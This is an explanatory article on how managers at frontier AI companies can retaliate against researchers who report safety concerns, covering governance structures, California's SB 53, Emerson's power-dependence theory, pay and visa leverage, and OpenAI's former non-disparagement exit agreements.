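# Managers' power over AI researchers and retaliation for reporting safety concerns

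## What it means to report a safety problem inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers build and test these models, so they are often the first to notice that a model is dangerous or that a colleague has misreported a test. A researcher who notices a problem usually tells a manager, who may have made the decision being reported and usually has a say in the researcher's pay, promotion and references. Retaliation is any harm that someone at the company does to the researcher because of the report. There is little systematic data on retaliation inside AI companies, and most research on what happens to people who report problems comes from universities and other industries.

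### Who decides and who knows

Researchers work in teams under managers, who answer to more senior managers and eventually to the executives. A board of directors oversees the executives. Some teams train models, some test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and some build safeguards to limit misuse.

People near the top of the company decide whether to hold back a release. At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and, by OpenAI's account, can recommend further testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, executives can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is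 in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then requires them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

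At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who run safety tests advise the executives, who make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. Its reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

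A researcher may see only part of the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work to senior staff on several other teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, no single team now has the whole picture. A researcher there could know that one test was too short without knowing whether another team had tested what it missed.

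Outsiders see much less than employees do. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. Companies bring in outside testers before a release, but they set the terms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they limit how much these testers can use a model, though the limits are higher than for ordinary customers. OpenAI also keeps results from the pre-release period under confidentiality agreements or subject to its approval, and has the final say over what appears in the document it publishes about each new model. Even so, the evaluator METR published an account of its pre-release work after OpenAI had reviewed it, and stated that the review had not changed its conclusions.

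In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to spot its risks. AI companies partly rely on their employees to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, lists escalation by employees as one way of detecting a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints.

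### Disagreement, safety concern, misconduct, whistleblowing

Suppose a researcher's team tests new models for hacking ability. The team planned ten days of tests on one model, but someone stopped the tests after three days and the company released the model. This example is invented, but AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has collected anonymous accounts from 2025 and 2026, including reports that safety evaluations of flagship models shrank from months to days. AIWI drew these accounts from public reporting and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

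Companies use dangerous-capability tests to estimate whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The length of a test therefore matters, because a short test can easily miss a dangerous ability, though it is much less likely to produce a false positive.

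Whether the researcher has found a safety problem depends on why and how the test lead stopped testing. The lead may have stopped because the scores had levelled off, written that reason down and discussed it with the team. If the researcher would have kept going, that is a technical disagreement of the kind competent people often have. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff in this position to consider whether the people who decided had good intentions, sound reasoning and a proper debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that anything has gone wrong.

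Suppose the scores were still climbing on the third day, and the team had not yet given the model the hacking tools that a real attacker would supply. If the researcher comes to believe that the released model could cause serious harm, that belief is a safety concern, even if nobody broke a rule. The executive who set the launch date may not have known what the other seven days were for. OpenAI's category is broader. It includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm, and its examples include gaps in the launch process.

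If a manager knew that the test was unfinished and recorded it as complete in the report that executives relied on, that is misconduct, meaning a person's breach of law, company policy or research integrity. It is misconduct even if the model is no more dangerous than before. At OpenAI, a breach of the company's own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. Whether such a breach qualifies therefore depends largely on what the manager knew, which is hard for a junior researcher to prove.

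An insider blows the whistle by disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Any of these problems except the plain disagreement can lead to whistleblowing. Sending the test logs to a board committee or a state attorney general counts, whether the logs reveal a lie or only a danger, but complaining to a teammate does not. Some definitions are narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes whistleblower protections as covering people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. Reporting that an honestly run test was too short does not fit that description well.

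The category also affects what the company does next. When OpenAI receives a credible allegation of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. A safety concern gets a review, which OpenAI expressly does not treat as a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The difference is fair, because an investigator can settle whether someone falsified a record but can't settle in the same way whether three days of testing was enough. But if the executives knew that the test had stopped early and released the model anyway, the reviewers could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the matter without addressing the researcher's worry about the model.

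### Why the danger is often lawful

Few laws govern how companies test AI models. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk without violating any existing law.

Bullock and Arnold consider a case close to the running example. A routine internal test shows that a new model, once a user has bypassed its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds protections that its own employees think are easy to defeat, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain that even this company had broken the law, although a prosecutor might find a charge that would succeed after a disaster. They attribute this uncertainty to law lagging behind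 new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its business was legal, and the courts took years to settle the question for the services that followed. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar point in a 2024 open letter, which asked for a "right to warn" about risks that no law yet covered.

That analysis dates from mid-2025, and a California law has since changed part of the answer. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their safety assessments before releasing a new frontier model. A materially false statement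 about compliance can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* adds that a company can also be fined for breaking the commitments in its own framework. No federal statute has displaced the state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that the main attempts to override state AI rules had been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement.

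The shortened test could therefore now be unlawful in California, depending on the facts. If the company announced that it had run all ten days, it may have made a false statement that the state can punish. If it announced nothing about the length, the answer depends on what it promised in its framework, and such promises can be loose. In the framework it publishes to satisfy the act, OpenAI commits to "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment and to a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The provisions on evaluation set no minimum length for a test, so a three-day test might well comply. The act is also aimed at catastrophes, defined as roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The damage from the cyberattack that Bullock and Arnold imagined would fall far below that dollar threshold.

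Lawfulness matters to the researcher as well as to the company, because many of the laws against retaliation cover only reports of lawbreaking.

### Whom a researcher can tell

People usually report a safety problem inside the company before going outside. AIWI, an advocacy group, has published six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, and four of them reported internally first. This is weak evidence about frontier AI companies in general, because there are only six cases, AIWI selected them, and one was at the carmaker Tesla, but the order is what one would expect.

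The direct manager can usually act fastest, by restarting the test or asking for a delay, but can also let the matter drop. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions first because, it says, judging them takes a lot of context. The manager's boss can overrule the manager's decision and knows more about the release schedule, but will probably hear the manager's account too.

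A compliance or legal office is outside the research hierarchy. It can collect documents and may be able to keep the researcher's name from the manager. At OpenAI, the compliance team runs an anonymous reporting line and can pass a safety concern to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, but OpenAI's policy doesn't give the team the power to stop a release itself. When investigators finish a misconduct case, they take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. A company's lawyers act for the company, even if they sympathize with the employee. At Anthropic, staff who want to report a breach of the company's safety policy can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, one recipient must be a board member.

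The board can overrule or replace the executives. OpenAI (2025) has stated that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns. That committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. But directors are not at the company every day, and the committee cannot delay a release over a shortened test unless someone tells it about the test.

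A regulator or other public authority can force a company to act. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, but only to enforce the law, and the three-day test may have been legal. OpenAI's staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the company's policy includes Congress among those authorities.

Publicity sometimes works where a private report has not, even though journalists cannot order a company to act. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, described one such case in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2022, a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India ran on the unreleased model GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then withdrew its denial after a former OpenAI employee's disclosure and questions from the press. But going public also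 tends to have the least legal protection. According to OpenAI's policy, European Union law may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no timely action or the danger to the public is imminent.

Independent safety evaluators are hard to place in this order, because some researchers talk to them as part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and believe all their outside contacts were part of their jobs.

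### Adverse action and retaliation

An adverse action is a harmful act against a worker, whatever the motive. Dismissal and demotion are the most obvious examples. Others include a poor performance rating, a smaller bonus, a lost project, a bad reference, and exclusion from the meetings where the team makes its decisions. Retaliation is an adverse action taken because the worker reported something.

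Suppose that a month after the researcher complained about the three-day test, the manager gives the next evaluation to somebody else. Losing work that matters to the researcher's career is an adverse action, but it is retaliation only if the complaint was a reason for the manager's decision. The manager may say, perhaps truthfully, that the other person knew the tools better.

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action that someone takes because a worker used the policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples range from attempted dismissal to a pattern of isolating a person. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion like this, a single report would shield a worker from criticism indefinitely. But the exclusion depends on whether the feedback was honest, and the manager who gave it knows that best.

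Excluding a researcher from a few meetings may leave no record, unlike dismissing them, and each omission has an innocent explanation. An AI company insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is one person's expectation, not a measure of what actually happens. But a manager can often impose such consequences without asking anyone else.

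## What a researcher depends on a single manager for

A manager's power over a researcher who reports a problem depends on what the researcher needs from that manager and whether anyone else can provide it. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962).

### Power as dependence

Emerson considers two people, A and B. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants things that A can grant or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson sets the two equal:

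Pab = Dba

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. The reverse also holds (Pba = Dab), because a manager also needs things from a researcher, such as results and expertise. Whoever needs the other less has a power advantage, which Emerson defines as the difference between the two powers. He did not specify exactly how B's wants and alternatives combine, so his theory helps to judge which of two researchers is more dependent but doesn't measure how dependent either one is.

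A researcher who knows what the manager controls may keep quiet even if the manager never uses this power or threatens to. The power also extends to unrelated matters. Emerson gives the example of someone drawn into crime by a person they depend on for love and respect. Likewise, a researcher who needs a manager's support for a promotion might drop a complaint about a test that has nothing to do with the promotion.

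When one person depends on another, the weaker person's values also shift until giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. In the example of the hacking test that stopped after three days instead of ten, the researcher might come to believe that three days was enough. The researcher may not know whether this is a sound second thought or just a belief that is easier to live with.

Colleagues limit what a manager can openly demand. In Emerson's example, a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back that demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. An AI researcher's colleagues might also object if a manager punished the researcher for reporting a safety concern, but only if they could tell what had happened. So for each thing a manager controls, it matters who else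 has a say and how easily others could spot an abuse.

### Ratings, promotions and pay

AI companies publish little about how they rate researchers, so the evidence comes mostly from job advertisements, press reports and a few insiders. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Performance and Talent Program Manager*, the company runs two review cycles a year, along with promotions and calibration. *Preparing for Calibrations*, written for managers at the software company Sourcegraph, describes a calibration meeting as one in which a group of managers goes through individual ratings and tries to agree on which are accurate and fair. Anthropic does not say in its advertisement who makes the final decision on a rating. But it wants review data to inform decisions about succession, which employees are critical and where people work, so a bad rating could affect more than a researcher's bonus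 for that year.

GitLab, another software company, has published its timetable in *Talent Assessment*. Under the 2026 schedule, managers rate their teams and nominate people for promotion in the last week of January, senior leaders hold calibration sessions in February, and the manager submits the final form in mid-March. Other people can challenge a rating before then, but much of what they know about the researcher's work probably comes from the manager who proposed the rating.

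Google introduced its current review system in May 2022 and describes it as the way an employee and a manager work together on the employee's career. Taro, a career-advice site and a weaker source, says a Google engineer's manager requests feedback from the engineer's peers, summarises it, and takes the summary to the committee that decides ratings and promotions. Managers now sit on that committee, which they didn't under the previous system. The rules may be somewhat different for DeepMind's researchers. If they are the same, peers and other managers influence the decision, but the researcher's own manager chooses what goes into the summary. A comment there that a researcher slows the team down could refer to a work habit or to the researcher's complaint about a test.

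Targets for low ratings can make misuse harder to detect. Victor reported in 2022, in *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers*, that Google had asked managers to put 6% of employees in the low-performing group, up from 2%, and that managers could use the ratings to withhold bonuses and stock. A manager who has to mark somebody down can conveniently choose the person who complained and cite the target as the reason. Managers also have discretion over top ratings. According to HR Katha's *Google overhauls performance ratings to sharpen focus on high achievers* (2025), Google's managers can give the top rating to more people from the 2026 pay cycle than before. A researcher who gets a good rating instead of the top one would struggle to prove that they deserved better.

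Promotion usually requires someone to make a case for the researcher, and if the manager never makes one, the researcher has no decision to appeal. The criteria may also be unwritten. At Amazon's cloud division, managers consider how much engineers use AI tools when deciding on promotions, although formal reviews don't count it, a person familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times (*Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*). At OpenAI, leaders historically rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, a 2025 account by a former employee who helped launch the coding product Codex. The former employee found this meritocratic, and it may well be, but it is hard for a researcher to contest someone else's opinion of whether an idea was good.

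Ratings then affect pay. Meta moved to two reviews a year in 2026, with a bonus after each, according to Fortune (2026). New equity grants depend on the average of the two ratings, and raises depend on the year-end review, as The Hans India reported in *Meta Plans Biannual Performance Reviews as Bonuses Continue Amid New Layoffs*. A low mid-year rating could therefore shrink a bonus immediately, and it would make up half of the average that determines the next equity grant.

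OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, though individual amounts probably vary widely. The company also offers performance-related bonuses to eligible staff, according to *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager* (2026), its advertisement for a personnel job. A direct manager is unlikely to set such amounts alone, since senior executives control the budget. Researchers can see their own bonus but usually not their colleagues', so they may notice a cut without being able to tell whether it was unfair. Those who would lose promised shares by leaving early have another reason not to risk dismissal.

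### Projects, computing power and publication

A direct manager often decides who runs the next evaluation, but more senior managers make larger changes. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said that when something is failing, Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation that shifts computing power and priorities. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a reorganisation of the 6,500-person unit put elite engineers to work labelling data, and that even Meta's chief technology officer called it "atrocious". When companies move people around this much, one more reassignment after a complaint won't attract much attention. The reassignment is easier to question if the researcher loses a project while the rest of the team keeps theirs.

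Researchers who study frontier models also need computing power, which few employers can supply. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former employee, says that nearly every other cost is negligible next to that of the specialised chips, and that one niche feature of Codex cost as much in chips as the entire infrastructure of the author's previous company. Executives decide how to divide computing power between large efforts. A manager who can decide which of a team's experiments run first can quietly stall one of them, and because chips are scarce, the delay rarely needs much explanation.

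How much a researcher depends on a single manager varies by company. At OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, according to the same former employee, researchers mostly pursued their own ideas, and small groups started projects without asking permission. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers, two arrived the next day. The Information also described OpenAI as having a flat structure, with relatively few managers over its technical teams. Emerson's theory implies that a researcher at such a company depends less on any one manager for interesting work. But OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 people during the former employee's year there, and it had begun to hire more senior leaders from outside, so this freedom may not have lasted.

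People above the direct manager often decide whether a researcher can publish. DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, as the Financial Times first reported in 2025 and Nolan (2026) recalled in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product, which a safety researcher may want to do. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Because several people take part in such a review, it is harder for one of them to abuse it. But the company can cite commercial secrecy to justify almost any refusal, and the researcher can't show outsiders the paper to prove the refusal wrong. A blocked paper also makes it harder for the researcher to find another job, because other employers can't read it.

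Authorship decisions are more visible. The head of a project, who may or may not be the researcher's manager, usually has the most influence over the list of authors. On a paper with many authors, such as DeepMind's paper on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold2, which has 29, a manager could explain leaving somebody out as a judgement about who contributed most. But the other authors know who did the work, and any of them can object before publication.

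### Visas and references

A work visa generally depends on the employer rather than on one manager. Anthropic sponsors visas for many roles and retains an immigration lawyer to help with them. A manager still has indirect influence, because if a poor rating leads to dismissal, a researcher on a sponsored visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. Other people at the company can see a dismissal and normally have to approve it, but they can't see a researcher's fear of being dismissed, which a manager can benefit from without ever mentioning the visa.

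A manager's opinion can affect a researcher's job prospects even after the researcher leaves. Candidates choose who gives a formal reference, so they can leave out a hostile manager, although the omission may prompt questions. They can't control informal references, in which a prospective employer gets a private opinion from a former manager or colleague the candidate did not name. That person alone decides what to say, and the candidate may learn only that they did not get an offer.

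The available evidence on references comes from universities. Times Higher Education's *'Subtle but persistent' power abuse in academia 'evades sanction'* (2026) describes interviews with staff who had experienced or seen gender-based violence, or who handled their institution's response to it. Senior academics had refused to provide references, kept people out of research groups and ignored complaints. The researchers noted that such "non-events" are hard to prove, because systems for reporting incidents have no way to record something that did not happen. Doctoral students probably depend more on one supervisor than AI researchers do on one manager, so these interviews help explain how the abuse works but not how common it is in AI companies.

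### Launches, metrics and who gets promoted

A manager can also hold back a researcher who raises concerns just by applying the company's standards, even if the manager breaks no rule and bears no grudge. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied this problem through interviews with 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, often on fairness rather than catastrophic risks, and four were machine-learning staff who did not focus on responsible AI. The team approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

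Most interviewees said the product teams were friendly, especially when the interviewees could give advice early. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Companies measured teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and it was hard to show the value of an ethics review in those numbers. One former intern looked for proof that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by addressing it, and found none. Ali and colleagues concluded that promotions depended on meeting deadlines and improving the numbers, so a careful employee who delayed a product risked their own career.

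Reorganisations made this worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the team had already tried. Interviewees had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships, which a reorganisation could suddenly end. A reorganisation might be a relief for someone with a hostile manager, though a new manager can usually read the old reviews.

Several interviewees felt personally at risk. One called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on" a product. Another had started a company's AI ethics work and then left, expecting that they would have to blow the whistle, without any protection, if something went wrong near a launch. Interviewees also thought that women and minorities faced greater risks, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

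These interviews are fairly old, and Ali and colleagues did not name the companies, so the interviews may be weak evidence about today's frontier AI companies. They also did not count cases of retaliation. Interviewees may have had more complaints than most people, although some of those who declined to talk may have had more to fear.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and larger survey of a different group, 217 software practitioners recruited in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than a third were software developers and 14% were data scientists. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% said they had at some point been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical.

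Olson and colleagues asked more questions of the 123 people who saw ethical issues in their employer's software. About 61% felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues, and a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Only 19% said they rarely or never told more senior colleagues what they thought. Of those who answered a follow-up question, about 27% said that speaking up rarely or never changed the product. People who spoke up more often also reported more influence, perhaps because persistence works or because people stop speaking up where nobody listens.

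Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their employer valued their opinions, which seems to conflict with what Ali and colleagues heard. The two results may be compatible, because Olson and colleagues asked whether people felt heard but didn't ask about retaliation. Their survey therefore can't show how many of the people who spoke up were punished for it. Their sample also consisted largely of white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of race, sex and country.

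In this survey, 22 people named release dates as their employer's main consideration when developing new features, and 14 of them thought that this interfered with how their teams handled ethical issues. But 57% of respondents named high-quality standards instead, so the launch pressure that Ali and colleagues described isn't universal in software.

### When the manager is the subject of the report

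In the worst version of the running example, the manager recorded the unfinished hacking test as complete. Before reporting this, the researcher has some power over the manager, who badly wants it kept quiet. If there are no other witnesses, the manager depends on the researcher alone for that silence. The researcher loses this power by making the report, but still depends on the manager for a rating, a project and perhaps a reference. So the researcher's position may be weakest just after the report. This is a deduction from Emerson's theory, not something he or anyone else observed in AI companies.

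After a researcher reports a safety concern, the manager has a motive to retaliate and can do so most freely where nobody else is watching. An investigator can compare a sudden bad rating with earlier ones, but would find it much harder to investigate a promotion case the manager never wrote or a discouraging remark to a friend at another company. Emerson's theory doesn't cover the manager's character, though, and some managers would never retaliate. Some reports are also mistaken, and the manager may then need protection from the accusation.

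### When the manager agrees but a superior objects

A sympathetic manager can ask for the test to resume, write a fair review and recommend the researcher to others. But the manager's own rating and bonus may depend on the executive who wants the model released. Emerson argued that a relationship between two people changes when one of them is also connected to a third. The executive may be able to change how the manager treats the researcher without ever dealing with the researcher directly, just by letting the manager know that the team has become a nuisance.

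A former engineer who had done ethics work at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a launch, and that the people at the top had no incentive to help. In such a company, protecting researchers only from their direct managers would not protect them from objections higher up.

Alex Turner's resignation from DeepMind's AI safety team in June 2026 shows how little internal support can achieve. Turner spent months arguing inside the company against a deal that let the US Department of Defense use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Nolan reported that he tried to win over Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, but the effort failed. Nolan's account contains no sign that anyone punished Turner for his opposition. The executives had the power to go ahead with the deal, and Turner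 lacked the leverage to stop them.

Weaker members of a group can increase their power by acting together, which Emerson calls coalition formation. A manager can reassign one researcher without much trouble, but not a whole research group that the company needs for its next model. More than 580 Google employees signed an open letter against the same deal, and in May a group of DeepMind staff in London began the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI company. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

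### Researchers with offers from rivals

One objection to this is that good AI researchers can simply leave. Emerson made the general point that an employee with other job offers depends less on the current employer, provided that moving doesn't mean giving up much. Demand for researchers is also high. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan reported. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. A manager's rating seems unlikely to do much harm to someone like him.

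Emerson also considered how groups keep valued members who could easily leave. In his hypothetical example, the most valued of five members is worth 5 to the group but depends on it only at level 1, because other groups would gladly take this person. This puts the group at a disadvantage of 4, so it gives the member status, in the form of prestige or money, until the member's dependence also reaches 5. Giving status to others doesn't change the position of the least valued member, who is worth only 1 to the group but depends on it at level 5. Google has similarly offered some DeepMind staff large retention and equity bonuses. A researcher who accepts one has more to lose by leaving or being dismissed.

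Critics of the objection also reply that the field is small and that employers ask former managers about candidates. There is some evidence that the field is small. Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, though it may have missed some. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A former manager's criticism would therefore only have to reach a few companies to hurt a researcher's job prospects. Former colleagues often already work at these companies. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, for example, many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta.

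The second part of the reply is plausible, but there seem to be no published figures on how often frontier AI companies consult former managers, or how often a bad informal reference loses someone a job. A company that badly needs researchers also has a reason to ignore a rival's complaints about a difficult employee. And 20,900 people are far too many to all know one another, although presumably far fewer specialize in testing models for dangerous abilities.

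Outside offers probably protect well-known researchers from most of what a manager can do to their pay and promotion. They do less for a junior researcher with no published papers, or for someone whose visa makes changing employers slow and risky. They also can't help a researcher who wants to get the hacking test finished before the model causes harm, because a researcher who leaves loses access to the model and the test logs.

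## Equity, non-disparagement clauses and confidentiality agreements

A researcher who quits no longer depends on a manager for ratings or projects, but may still depend on the company. It may control when former employees can sell their shares, and may hold them to agreements that restrict what they can say. Executives and lawyers usually set these terms, so even a sympathetic manager can't do much to change them.

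### Vesting and share sales

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's property, in stages. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two years keeps half of it. Companies do not normally take back equity once it has vested. According to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024), equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and people accept lower starting salaries to get it. Taking back vested equity is therefore much like taking back wages.

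Even vested shares are of limited use to someone who can't sell them. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its staff have relied on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, and former employees typically sold months after current staff, according to CNBC reporting republished by Newsio (2024). The company could decide who took part. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's earlier rules also penalised former employees who had joined competitors. Anyone with millions of dollars in unsold shares had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if nobody there had threatened them.

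OpenAI changed this policy in June 2024 and promised to treat current and former employees equally, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, with a limit of $30 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Employees had to wait two years before selling. Former staff could also take part in a sale of about $7 billion that OpenAI completed in August 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, which would eventually let former employees sell without waiting for the company to organise a sale.

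### What departing employees had to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI used vested equity to get departing employees to sign an exit agreement. Its separation letter required anyone with vested shares to sign a release within 60 days to keep those shares, according to an excerpt from the news site Vox that Hasnain posted. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide.

The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Bullock and Arnold point out that it covered even criticism based on facts that were already public. If the researcher from the hacking test had left OpenAI and signed, the clause would have barred them from calling the testing inadequate, even after the company published a report on the model that any outsider could criticize on the same grounds.

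Signing also made people liable for any damages OpenAI suffered if they broke the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, quotes the clauses and notes that this liability was unlimited. Another clause required people to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Outsiders therefore could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet.

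According to Scholl's post, the non-disparagement terms go back to at least 2017. The threat to equity seems to have come later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dated it to 2019. A person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit, said in a reply to the post that they had no equity to lose.

In the post, Scholl and his co-authors estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. They worked from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people they had first named as possible signatories replied that they had never signed.

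It is also unclear how much criticism the agreements prevented. A former OpenAI employee who had signed one, and who now works at the evaluator METR, replied to the post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. This person had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Others may have read the clause more cautiously, especially if they couldn't afford a lawsuit.

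### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and on forecasting AI development at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On May 11 he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. The equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million for the equity, while Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on labour law, gives a figure of about $1.7 million.

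Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still couldn't say everything, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that even acknowledging the exit agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Davies (2024) reported in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* that Altman called the provision one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him as chief executive, and added "I did not know this was happening and I should have".

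Vox then obtained company documents that made it harder to believe Altman hadn't known about the provision. According to Gizmodo, Altman and Kwon had signed some of the documents that let OpenAI take back equity. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay. Executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew.

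Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2025 court declaration, accusing Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he had known. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2025). The judge declined to accept the brief filed with the declaration and did not decide whether Markov was right.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, according to NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore said the release covered a majority of past employees.

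The memo covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his vested shares. He could not have known this when he refused.

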